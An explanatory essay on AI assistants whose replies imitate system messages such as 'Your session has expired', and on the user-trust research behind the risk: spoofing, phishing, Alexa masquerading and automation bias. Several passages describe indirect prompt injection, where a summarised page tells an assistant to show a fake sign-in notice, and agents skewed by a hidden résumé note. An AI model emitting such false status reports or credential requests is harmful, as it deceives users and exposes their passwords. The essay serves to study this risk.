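# AI assistants that imitate system messages, and why users trust them

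## System messages and assistant messages

A system message is a message that an operating system, browser or application issues because it has detected a condition such as a full disk or a dropped connection. For decades, people have mostly been right to believe these messages. AI assistants, programs like ChatGPT and Claude that answer people with text from a language model, can display the same sentences on the same screens when no such condition has been detected. Sometimes the assistant does this by mistake, and sometimes it does so because an outsider planted the words or the business that runs the assistant wanted them there.

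In all these cases the result is an interface imitation, which is assistant output that looks or reads like a system message although the system did not issue it. Machine-voiced text is a broader term that covers both imitations and genuine system messages. It means any text worded as if it came from the device or service itself, not from a person or a character. "Upload complete" is machine-voiced, while "I've uploaded it for you" is not. If no upload took place, the second sentence is still a false status report, which is an assistant's untrue statement about an error, an action, a permission or the state of a system.

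The discussion below uses one example, the message "Your session has expired. Sign in again to continue." Most people who bank online have seen some version of it.

### Why a system message deserves belief

When a customer signs in to a bank's website, the bank's server creates a random value called a session secret and sends it to the customer's browser, usually in a cookie. The browser sends the secret back with later requests, so the server can recognise the customer without asking for a password on every page. NIST's *Session Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits both the time since the customer last signed in and the time since the customer last did anything. The service must end the session when either limit is reached. OWASP's *Test Session Timeout (OTG SESS 007)*, from a foundation that works on web security, adds that the server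 must enforce the timeout. It recommends a maximum of 15 minutes for home banking, while a public forum might allow an hour.

The customer sees "Your session has expired" because a timer ran out and the server stopped accepting the session token, which triggered the code that displays the message. If the customer had clicked something a minute earlier, the message would not have appeared. The message is worth believing because it depends on the state it reports, which the program has detected and, in this case, caused.

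Error messages work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Error Messages in Windows 7*, an old design guide whose principles Microsoft says still largely apply, defines an error message as one about a problem that has already occurred. It says that good error messages depend on good error handling: the program has to give each problem its own code, determine the specific cause whenever it can, and keep the details. When the cause is unknown, the guide recommends admitting that rather than guessing. The messages in its gallery of bad examples are harsh, baffling or pointless. Its candidate for the worst error message ever, from Windows XP, accurately but unnecessarily told users that a program could not start because Windows was shutting down.

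A bug can make a program misreport its own state, but the more serious weakness is that a message may come from somebody else. Spoofing, which means making a message appear to come from a source that did not send it, is much older than AI assistants. Fake login screens and bogus virus alerts are familiar forms. Engineers address spoofing with a trusted path, a channel that assures the user that a message comes from the system and that the reply goes only to it. NIST's glossary entry *trusted path* specifies that only the user or the system's security functions can activate such a channel, and that untrusted software cannot imitate it. A secure attention key such as Control-Alt-Delete is one way to activate it. Everyday messages rarely meet that standard. In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (2012), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues complained that even the windows in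 which desktop operating systems asked for passwords often gave "scant evidence" of a trusted path.

### How an assistant's reply reaches the screen

An assistant message is text that the language model generates and the user sees as the assistant's reply. The host application is the program that displays these replies and controls the rest of the screen around them.

The host application first assembles the model's input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each with a role that specifies its source. The role is "user" for what the person types, "developer" for instructions from the maker of the product, "tool" for the output of other programs, "assistant" for earlier replies, and "system" for text that OpenAI itself adds to steer the model. This last name is confusing because such text is often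 invisible to the user and is unrelated to system messages in the ordinary sense. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to these roles.

The model then predicts text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next; the software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small predictions:

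P(reply | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × P(token 3 | input, tokens 1–2) × …

The token "expired" scores highly after "Your session has" because the phrase often continues that way in the model's training text. The server's clock can affect the reply only if somebody has put information about it into the input.

Finally, the host application displays the finished text in the conversation, rendering any markup for bold type, headings or links. No step in this basic process checks the sentence against the session.

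If the assistant queries the bank's account service and the service refuses because the session has ended, the refusal enters the conversation as a tool message. That message comes from a program that did detect the state, so a reply based on it will probably be true. But the reply is still a prediction. The model can misread the tool message, or write the same sentence after a tool message about something else. The tool message therefore deserves more trust than the reply, but OpenAI notes that users see tool messages only in some cases.

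In products that outside developers build on OpenAI's models, the assistant also cannot detect how its output relates to what a person sees, according to OpenAI. A sentence that the model wrote as a sample for a web design lesson could appear as plain text in a support window. The label "assistant" does not prove that the model wrote the words under it, because developers can put text the model never generated into the input as "assistant" messages.

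### One sentence from four origins

The bank's application usually shows the session notice outside any conversation, in a dialog box or on a sign-in page that replaces what the customer was reading. A password entered there goes to the service that ended the session.

Suppose a customer is halfway through a loan form in a chat with the bank's assistant. A step fails for a reason unrelated to the session, and the model writes "Your session has expired. Sign in again to continue" because those words are likely to follow a stalled exchange. The session has not expired, and nobody intended to deceive the customer. If the customer signs in again through the usual page, they lose a few minutes and perhaps the half-completed form, and the real fault goes unnoticed. If they type their password into the chat, it stays in the transcript, where people and programs that shouldn't have it may be able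 to read it.

A document could also have supplied the words. The customer might ask the assistant to summarise a web page that contains instructions for assistants to display the notice with a link. If the assistant complies, the

page has succeeded in an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an assistant follows instructions placed in content it reads, as if its user had given them. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), a security study of third-party apps inside ChatGPT, gives nearly the same example, a false notice that the session has expired and that the user must re-enter an OpenAI password. Wang and colleagues argue that nothing in the interface lets the user tell a genuine platform message from a fake one, because the chat presents all model output uniformly. This is an inference from the design and from other attacks that worked. They left the fake notice itself to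 future work, so they did not measure how often a model would display it or a person would obey it.

The remaining possibility is that the operator, the business or developer that deploys an assistant and sets its instructions, scripted the sentence. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, explains that operators typically work through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may not be able to see, and that they can also inject text into the conversation. The script may be honest, with the assistant passing on that the operator's server has ended the session. But an operator could also have the sentence appear ten minutes into every chat, to push anonymous visitors into creating accounts or to cut short a complaint. The customer cannot inspect the server to check whether it really ended the session, and the model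 has only the information the operator gave it.

In the three chat cases, the customer reads the same words in the same typeface. The customer cannot tell from the reply whether anything happened to the session or who will receive the password.

### Five kinds of machine-voiced text

Microsoft's *Messages (Design basics)* sorts the messages of Windows programs into errors, warnings, confirmations and notifications. Assistants' messages need slightly different categories, partly because assistants often tell people what a service allows and because the harm from a false message depends on what the reader does next.

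| Kind | Example | What the user should believe or do | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | "Payment sent." | Believe that an action took place; stop checking | A missed deadline or lost work, discovered late |
| Error | "Upload failed. Try again later." | Believe that something went wrong; retry, repair or give up | Duplicate orders, needless repairs, abandoned tasks |
| Security warning | "Suspicious activity detected on your account." | Believe in a threat; respond quickly | A harmful "fix", a payment to a fraudster, needless alarm |
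| Request for credentials or approval | "Enter your six-digit code to continue." | Hand over a secret or a permission | A stolen account, or an action the user did not want |
| Notice of policy or limits | "Refunds are not available after 30 days." | Accept that something is forbidden or unavailable | A lost entitlement, an unnecessary purchase, help not sought |

Requests for credentials (passwords, codes or tokens that prove identity) are the obvious danger, but false status reports deserve more worry than they tend to get. Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, makes the visibility of system status its first design principle and compares it to a mall map that shows people where they are. Shoppers with a wrong map discover the error when they reach the wrong shop, but a person who reads a false "Payment sent" message has a reason to stop checking and may learn the truth only when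 the creditor writes.

Requests for approval carry a different risk, because a false description of what people are approving can do lasting damage. Microsoft considers a warning appropriate before a risky action if the consequences are significant or hard to undo, so people see genuine approval requests when a wrong answer can do serious harm.

Chat software often reaches a limit without notifying the user. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, for example, the software drops part of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not be aware of this. If an assistant says it can no longer see the start of the conversation, it might be reporting a real limit or inventing one, and the user has little to check the claim against.

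Whether a message is an error, a warning or plain information depends on its wording as well as on the facts. Microsoft's error guide shows how one situation, a web page that cannot load an unsigned add-on, can be presented as an error ("cannot load"), a warning (the page "might not behave as expected") or information about the user's settings. The wording also determines how alarming the message is, and in an assistant, the model may generate that wording.

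The session-expired notice is a status report followed by a request for credentials, and each part depends on the other. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that an attacker who steals a password by spoofing must deceive the user twice, by giving them a reason to enter it and by presenting a place to enter it that they will trust. "Your session has expired" provides the reason, and in a chat, the familiar text box underneath may provide the place.

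### Identifying, believing and acting

A user's response to a false system message raises three separate questions: does the user identify the source, believe the content, and act on it? A customer may think the session notice comes from the bank, believe it, and still close the tab because the loan can wait. Another may suspect that something is wrong but sign in anyway because there seems to be no other way to continue.

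The experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues shows how much the separation matters. They paid 504 people to evaluate online games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly controlled, displayed a copy of the Windows or Mac OS window that asks for the device password. Ninety-five people typed a password that they later admitted was genuine, and the researchers classed them as compromised. The exit survey gave everyone who had not entered a genuine password a list of possible reasons. Of the 356 people who answered, 209 worried that the software they were supposed to install might do harm, 180 said they did not know which credentials to enter, and only 173 gave as one of their reasons that the window was meant to steal their password. The researchers called this last group "wise" to the attack, and called people who had seen the window but kept their password for other reasons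 "oblivious".

A study that counted only stolen passwords would have treated many of those refusals as successful detection. Even 173 may be too high, because the survey raised the idea of theft with people who might not have thought of it. The percentages do not apply to chat, because the windows were drawn on a web page with borders and buttons that an assistant's plain sentence lacks. A study of chat would still need to ask people why they refused.

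Research on assistants finds a later gap, between noticing a risk and acting on it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé could skew the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6 percent of participants perceived the deception, although three quarters had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Participants who were aware of a risk often did not protect themselves. Corrupted advice differs from an imitated system message, so the rate for session notices could be higher or lower. Still, measuring suspicion alone would have overstated how well these people protected themselves.

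Users can also believe a system-style message when they know the assistant wrote it. A bank customer may know that a chatbot wrote "Your session has expired" and still believe it because they assume the bank's assistant can see their session, which is sometimes true.

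## How people judge whether a message comes from the system

A bank customer who reads "Your session has expired" cannot look inside the bank's server to check. People instead rely mostly on four cues: how a message looks or sounds, whether they have seen or heard it before, whether what it describes makes sense for the device, and whether it fits what they were doing when it appeared. These cues are usually reliable, because most messages that fit all four are genuine. But a false message can fit them too, because none of them depends on whether what the message reports has actually happened.

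### Five messages in Alexa's voice

Voice assistants are a useful comparison with chatbots because listeners have little besides the words and the voice to judge by. Amazon's Alexa speaks for both Amazon's own functions and "skills", which are apps by outside developers, usually in the same voice. By 2019 developers had written more than 47,000 skills. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 people about this, of whom 103 were students at a US university and 134 were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About half of the 237 owned an Alexa device.

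Before explaining anything, the researchers asked participants whether "everything Alexa says is programmed by Amazon". Overall, 62.4 percent wrongly believed that it was, as did 68.9 percent of owners. Participants also watched a video in which a man tells Alexa his name so that a skill can read him a bedtime story. Both Amazon and the skill's developer would receive the name, but 41.4 percent believed that only Amazon would. This second mistake is more harmful when a skill asks for credentials, because people who think Amazon is speaking will also think that only Amazon hears the answer.

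The researchers then explained what skills are and who writes them, and excluded 51 people who failed attention checks. The remaining participants therefore knew that an outsider might have written what Alexa said. They listened to five recorded clips in a fixed order and, after each one, judged whether it was a real system message or a fake.

| Message | Origin | What the listener should do |
|---|---|---|
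| "You seem to be disconnected from Wi-Fi." | Fake | Hold down the circle button to reconnect |
| "There was a problem with the requested skill's response." | Real | Nothing |
| "Sorry, something is wrong with this device." | Fake | Restart it or visit an Amazon web page |
| "Sorry, I'm not sure about that." | Real | Nothing |
| "Sorry, before using this device you need to connect your Amazon account." | Fake | Connect an account |

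The researchers used private skills to produce the three fake messages. Of all participants, 88.6 percent believed the Wi-Fi message was real. Anyone who followed its advice would have started a hard reset of the device.

Among frequent owners, who had owned Alexa for at least a year and used it several times a day, 92.7 percent believed the Wi-Fi message. That is 38 of 41 people, about two more than expected from the overall rate, which is too small a difference to show that experience makes people more gullible. Major, Huang and colleagues (2020) returned to the same data in a paper with the same title, *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, and found statistically significant differences between groups on only one question, which asked who programs what Alexa says. It is safer to conclude that long use of Alexa gave people no visible advantage in recognising a fake.

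The students also explained their answers about the Wi-Fi message and the account message, and the researchers sorted these explanations into categories. Apart from the vague and empty ones, most explanations were about whether the message made sense for the device or sounded real. A third of the students thought that one of the fake messages described something that made sense. One student accepted the Wi-Fi message because "WiFi is necessary for Alexa function". Another rejected it because "I am not sure that Alexa has anything to do with Wifi". Both students considered whether the message made sense for the device, but it was fake, so the first student was wrong despite understanding the device better.

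Familiarity misled people more directly. One student wrote "I've heard this one before" about a message the researchers had invented. Another relied on the voice, writing "It sounds official?" Fewer than a tenth of the students gave such reasons, but their answers show that a known voice can easily make a new sentence seem familiar.

People need to know what the device can do to judge whether a message makes sense, and many did not. In the survey, 79.3 percent thought they could check the Wi-Fi connection by asking Alexa and 90.7 percent thought they could mute it that way, both of which the researchers counted as wrong. In one video, the researchers' own skill offered to turn on parental controls, which users could not set by voice at the time. Only 3 percent of participants recognised it as the work of a third party. However, most participants did not believe they could change their Amazon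 password by voice. People may have firmer expectations about a few sensitive actions, and a fake message that violated those expectations might fool fewer people than the Wi-Fi message did.

Amazon's Echo speakers have one sign that a skill cannot control, a light that flashes blue while a third-party skill is running and red for at least one genuine error message. No student mentioned it. Major and colleagues suspect that people pay little attention to the light, which would make it a poor safeguard. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the light was visible in the survey's videos but the system messages were audio clips, which could not show it.

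The survey measured only what people believed about the source. Major and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little evidence to say whether listeners would have complied with the fake messages. They also did not count how many published skills contain such messages, although other researchers have demonstrated voice masquerading, in which a malicious skill impersonates the assistant.

### Believing fakes and believing everything

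A person who answered "real" to every clip would have accepted the Wi-Fi message too. To tell discernment from habit, one needs two numbers: the percentage of people who accept genuine messages, H, and the percentage who accept fakes, F. The difference between them measures how well people tell the two apart:

discrimination = H − F

A trusting group that accepts nearly every message and a suspicious group that rejects nearly every message can both score zero, because neither treats fake messages differently from genuine ones.

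For the fake Wi-Fi message, F was 88.6 percent, so H − F would have been only 11.4 percentage points even if every participant had accepted both real messages. As a group, participants had at most a slight ability to pick out this fake. The 88.6 percent figure does not separate participants who found the message convincing from those who believe whatever Alexa tells them.

The choice of clips makes this harder to settle. All three fakes asked the listener to do something and neither real message did, so a participant who distrusted every request would have seemed good at spotting fakes. Answers to the videos suggest that people did not accept everything. When the user in one video asked for the quiz show Jeopardy, 79.7 percent recognised that a third party had made the skill, perhaps because it opens with the voice of the show's host. Only 33.3 percent recognised a third-party skill when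 Alexa's own voice read baseball scores from it.

An older experiment on websites allows a proper comparison. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 university students and staff to decide which of a series of sites were fraudulent copies. The scored part had 7 genuine sites and 12 fakes. On average, participants accepted about 75 percent of the genuine sites and 47 percent of the fakes, a difference (H − F) of about 28 points. They could tell the sites apart somewhat, but were wrong about 40 percent of the time, even though they knew that fakes were present and had nothing else to attend to.

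Participants' scores depended a lot on where they looked. Five participants judged sites only by what was on the page, such as logos, layout, language and working links. One of them said of the address bar, "I never look at the letters and numbers up there." These five judged 6, 7, 7, 9 and 9 of the 19 sites correctly, while calling every site genuine would have scored 7. The group was very small, but the difference between its scores and those of most groups that also looked outside the page was statistically significant. The man with the highest score, 18, typed web addresses into a second browser window and compared the pages that came up with the ones in the study.

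The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage, at an address that had two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including an account holder with expert knowledge of security, who thought that part of the address matched what he remembered. Seventeen people mentioned the page's content as a reason for trusting it, and several liked its animated bear so much that they reloaded the page to watch it again. One participant reasoned that the animation "would take a lot of effort to copy". Copying a file takes very little effort, but people seem to judge how hard something is to forge by how hard the original was to make.

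Those who were wrong about this page were also more confident than the two who were right, with an average of 4.2 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Appearance also misled people about genuine pages. About three quarters of participants rejected a real login page from the broker E*Trade, which was designed for mobile users, had no graphics and used an address at another company's domain. Users can thus trust a polished fake more than a plain but genuine notice. *Deceit and Deception*, a large user study of phishing, found that endorsement logos made pages at deceptive addresses seem more authentic, while too much talk of security made pages seem less authentic. If that holds for short messages, a calm "Your session has expired" may be more convincing than an urgent warning about hackers.

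### Signs that people do not miss

A web page cannot change the browser's address bar or padlock, but it can draw imitations of them. Dhamija and colleagues built a fake PayPal page with an imitation address bar and security signs, and about four in five participants believed it was real. Some participants trusted a padlock more when it appeared inside the page than when the browser displayed it. Others clicked on a logo from Verisign, a company that vouches for websites, and saw a genuine Verisign page confirming the identity of the real bank, not of the site they had open.

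Signs of this kind protect only people who notice when one is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this with 67 customers of one bank, who did ordinary tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. They had to log in for every task after the first. Before the third task, the researchers removed the signs that the connection was encrypted, and nobody withheld their password.

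For the next login, the researchers removed the site-authentication image, a picture that each customer chooses in advance and the bank displays above the password box. A forger would not know which picture to show, so customers can use it to recognise the real site. The bank's customers had instructions to check for the picture before logging in, but 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts typed their passwords without it.

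Bravo-Lillo and colleagues report that a one-sentence notice told users the image was temporarily unavailable because of system maintenance. This gave users a reason for the absence of the image that would have exposed the fake. Only one task removed the image in this way, so the experiment cannot separate people who believed the notice from people who never looked for the image. The participants were also using a university's laptop for a university's study, and some may have trusted that setting more than they would trust an unfamiliar computer.

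Schechter and colleagues also tested whether people behave naturally in security experiments. Some participants used invented accounts and played a customer, such as a doctor catching up on errands. They behaved significantly less securely than participants who used their own accounts. This finding matters for surveys like the one on Alexa, in which a wrong answer had no consequences for the participant. The same people might be more careful with a speaker in their own kitchen. But at home they would not have the survey's advance warning that some messages might be fake.

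### A password request in the middle of a game

In all these studies, people were either looking for fakes or following a researcher's instructions on a known website. The password-window experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues was closer to ordinary life, where false messages arrive while people are busy with something else. Its 504 participants were reviewing online games when the copied password window appeared.

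The researchers prepared eleven versions, which differed mainly in the reason they gave for wanting a password:

- Some Windows users saw a page announcing that the game needed Silverlight, a browser add-on from Microsoft. Four seconds later came a copy of the User Account Control window, which Windows uses to ask permission before it installs software.
- Other Windows users saw only that the game was being prepared, followed by a copy of a more general password window with the browser's name in its heading.
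- Mac users saw a request to install Apple's QuickTime, in some versions after a window describing the software and in others without one.

Each design also had a variant that gave the user no working way to close the window. One variant dropped an earlier instruction to enlarge the browser, which the researchers had included to make the fake less conspicuous.

The researchers could not test whether a typed password was genuine without breaking into participants' computers, so they had to get people to admit it. The exit survey displayed the number of characters a participant had typed and asked whether they were a real password. Anyone who denied it then had to say whether the researchers could collect the text for analysis, which gave people who had lied a good reason to admit it. Of the 142 people who typed something, 95 admitted that it was their real password. Another nine denied it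 but would not let the researchers see what they had typed. As many as 104 people, about a fifth of all participants, may have typed their real password.

The results fit the idea that people question a password request less when something has just happened to explain it. When the password window followed an announced installation of Silverlight, 57 of 192 people gave up a real password, and 67 reported thinking that the window was trying to steal it. When the page had said only that the game was being prepared, 17 of 93 gave up a password and 51 suspected theft. The difference in suspicion was statistically significant, but the difference in stolen passwords was not after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The two windows also looked different, so the announcement may not explain all of the difference in suspicion.

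In some versions, the page advised people to verify that Microsoft was the publisher before installing the software, and the fake window named Microsoft. The researchers hoped that checking the name would reassure people and keep them from questioning the window itself. An assistant could create similar false reassurance by inviting a customer to check a reference number it had made up.

Removing the way to close the window made little difference. People gave up passwords in 20 percent of cases without it and 18 percent of comparable cases with it, a gap that chance can easily explain. Mac users gave up far fewer passwords than Windows users, 8 of 101 with the extra description window and 4 of 92 without it. The researchers had put more work into the Windows copies, so they warn against concluding that Mac users are harder to deceive.

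A few months later, they repeated one of the most effective versions, the Silverlight installation without the advice about the publisher, with 199 new participants. This time 41 people, or 21 percent, admitted to entering a real password, compared with 27 percent in the first run. The groups were small enough that sampling error could explain the difference. Allowing for that error, the second run puts the rate between about 15 and 26 percent.

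Real attacks may succeed less often. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite records from the servers of criminals who used fake virus scans to sell worthless software. About 5 percent of the computers that displayed a scan reported a completed installation. Participants in the experiment may have trusted researchers from a known university not to send them to a dangerous site. But a criminal could improve on the experiment, for example by avoiding the small mistakes in the copied windows or by offering something people wanted more than a free game.

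### Keeping a password without noticing the trick

In the repeat experiment, 158 people did not admit to giving up a real password, but only 63 of them were "wise" to the attempted theft, and the other 95 were "oblivious". The reasons people chose most often were that the software might damage their computer and that they did not want to install anything new.

One participant in the first experiment said they were not the computer's administrator and did not know the password, then added, "If I had known the password, I probably would have entered it."

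The two labels are rough. In the repeat experiment, 52 people typed something and 41 admitted it was their real password, so the "oblivious" group appears to include eleven people who typed something else, some perhaps because they suspected a trick. The "wise" group may be too large. When asked after the researchers revealed the deception in the first experiment, only 16 to 25 percent of those who had withheld their passwords said they had been sure the website was imitating the window.

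The other refusals still have value. A person who never installs software at a website's request is following a good rule, which works whether or not they can recognise a copied window. But the rule protects them only from requests to install software. The bank customer whose loan form has stalled and whose chat now displays the session notice is not installing anything, knows which password to enter, and badly wants to finish the form. None of the most common reasons for refusing in the experiment apply to this customer, so the experiment may overstate how many people would refuse this kind of message.

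People who saw through the copied windows often noticed a flaw in the copy. Many were suspicious of an empty username field that the real window would usually have filled in. Some Mac users saw that the window was not in the centre of the screen, and others noticed that the cancel button was missing. One participant remembered installing Silverlight before without having to enter a password. Another used Exposé, a Mac feature that displays all open windows, and saw that the supposed system window existed only inside the browser. This last method is the most reliable because it relies on the operating system and would have worked even on a flawless copy.

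### The same cues in a chat window

A fake system message in a chat is just a sentence, so it has no badly drawn border or blank username field to give it away. In this respect a chat user is closer to an Alexa listener, who hears the same voice whatever the source of the words. But a chat user can reread the message, and the screen around the conversation may show signs that the assistant doesn't control, such as the address bar or the application's own dialog boxes. Some people in 2006 ignored the address bar even though it was visible the whole time. These signs help only if the user knows that a real session notice would appear there and remembers this at the right moment.

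None of these experiments put a false notice into a chatbot's reply, so the 88.6 percent for Alexa and the 21 percent for the password window are not estimates for chat. People might be warier of a chatbot, which they know can make mistakes, than of a message that seems to come from Windows. They might also have more trouble deciding whether a chatbot's message makes sense. Alexa's owners could learn over time what their speaker was able to do, but banks' assistants may differ in whether they can access the customer's session, with nothing on the screen to show the difference.

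Familiar wording and good timing are also poor evidence that a message comes from the system. Because a language model predicts likely words, its false system messages will usually have the standard wording and suit the moment. The assistant has the conversation in its input, including the step that just failed, while the criminals behind a fake virus scan have to guess what their victim is doing.

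## Why people follow machine advice without checking it

A bank customer may sign in again because a chatbot wrote "Your session has expired", without first checking another page of the bank's website. If that page still shows their balance, the session has probably not expired. Psychologists who study pilots and other operators of complex machines use the term automation bias for this tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the term to AI systems and warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to control them.

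Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a customer whose payment has failed may assume it went through because the assistant has not mentioned a problem. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without verifying it or despite evidence against it, as when a customer obeys the false session notice while their balance is still on the screen.

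### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

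Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. These 100 events were spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The students with the automated aid had an extra panel that announced events and indicated which action to take. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

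For six of the 100 events, the aid gave no message, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Those instructions were close to false system messages. In a follow-up experiment with the same software, for instance, the aid sometimes reported that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

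Splitting the average scores by type of event shows that the aid still helped overall. The 6.0 figure is the total minus the other two rows.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

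Relying on the aid was therefore a reasonable policy that failed badly on particular occasions. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points, on average, on the events it got wrong. If f is the share of events that an aid gets wrong, its benefit disappears when

(1 − f) × 13 = f × 52

which gives f = 0.2. An aid that erred on one event in five would have done no good on balance, assuming that people relied on it just as much and that every event mattered equally. In banking the events do not matter equally. Handing a password to a thief once can cost more than many correct status reports save.

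Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these results well. Its instructions were right 94 percent of the time, but the students who used it put the figure at about 82 percent on average. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Attention and the reminder to verify

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute such errors to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend to the ones they must do themselves and neglect the one the aid is supposed to handle. Checking an aid that is usually right almost never turns up anything, so people check less. They add that a person may even look at the display that contradicts the aid without taking in what it shows. They found these effects in experts as well as beginners and concluded that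 practice alone does not remove them.

The account fits the simulator, where the joystick task ran continuously, and a customer halfway through a loan form. But if the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, and Skitka found no significant improvement. The students with the aid did not find the work any easier either. Perhaps some of them stopped looking at the gauges and did nothing useful with the attention they saved.

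Telling people to check did little to prevent errors. In the follow-up experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a difference to either type of error. Training that told students they must verify every instruction did not reliably help.

One kind of training did reduce commission errors. Students who learned about both errors and how to prevent them followed, on average, 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. They still followed more than two in five, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Many chatbots display a standing reminder to check important answers. That reminder is more like the "Verify" prompt than the training, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

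These participants were students doing a simplified task, with only course credit at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Skitka also reports that automation bias remained a problem in a companion study of two-pilot crews. Professional skill and a second pilot do not seem to be enough to prevent it.

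### The belief that machines are safer

People who are not busy may also skip the check, because they think a machine is unlikely to be wrong or dishonest. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media psychology at Penn State, uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, impartial or secure than people. Sundar suggests that people trust machines with secrets because they assume a machine does not gossip and has no unlawful plans for their data, though the people who run the machine may have such plans.

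For *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim asked 160 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk, to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent. They presented the agent to some people as a human and to others as a machine. After giving the flight details, the agent asked for credit card information. The researchers also used five statements about dealing with machines to measure how strongly each person believed that machines are superior.

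On average, participants were more willing to give their card details to the machine agent than to the human one. The difference came from those who believed in machines. The stronger their belief, the more willing they were to disclose to the machine agent, but belief had no effect on disclosure to the human one. People without the belief treated both agents alike. This pattern supports Sundar and Kim's explanation better than the average difference alone would, because a flaw in the human agent's manner should have put off everybody.

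According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, participants in the experiment reported whether they intended to give the card details, but did not actually give them. Telling a researcher that they would is easier than giving a card number to a stranger.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to an assistant that writes like a system message. The bank's chatbot and its session timer are both machines, so someone who trusts machines might trust either. Wording could still matter, because Sundar thinks that people with high trust in machines need only subtle signs that they are dealing with one, and "Session expired" is a stronger sign than "I think you may need to sign in again, sorry!" If he is right, an assistant that switches from a chatty manner to a terse notice may gain credibility with the people most inclined to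 believe it. Sundar and Kim did not test this, because they compared a human with a machine.

### When people reject a machine's advice

Other experiments found that people are too reluctant to use machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants bet on forecasts from a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. People seemed to forgive a human forecaster's errors more readily than a model's.

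In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that participants gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. This preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with experience in forecasting.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can distrust a machine in general and still follow its advice when busy. Aversion to machine advice is most likely after people have seen the machine make a mistake, or when they have an opinion of their own that they value. It also appears in experiments where people choose an adviser in advance, with time to think about its record. The students in Skitka's experiment had to respond within seconds while doing another task, and they followed an aid even though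 they underestimated its reliability.

Among the 303 people Li and colleagues studied, those who had experienced or heard of problems with AI trusted it less than the others did, averaging 3.65 versus 4.30 on a five-point scale. They also said they checked its output more often. When the researchers compromised the agents, this group noticed something wrong in 9.5 percent of cases, compared with 5.0 percent for the others. Such caution may nearly double the chance of noticing an attack, but the more cautious group still missed about nine in ten.

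False system messages give people few reasons to start distrusting machine advice, because people often never find out that the messages were false. For example, when a customer sees a false notice that their session has expired and signs in again, the sign-in works, which seems to confirm the notice.

### A chatbot that turned bad

Flight aids give short commands about gauges, but a chatbot can also explain its advice, answer objections and guide a person through menus. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when a chatbot gives harmful advice. They told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help them set it up. Participants then changed the security settings of a working copy of Windows, with the chatbot beside it on the screen.

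The researchers had trained two versions of the chatbot, one that gave mostly sound advice and one that gave harmful advice with plausible reasons, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. Everyone used the sound version for their first three tasks and the harmful version for the last two, without being told of the switch. The order of the tasks varied, so each piece of bad advice came up for some participants.

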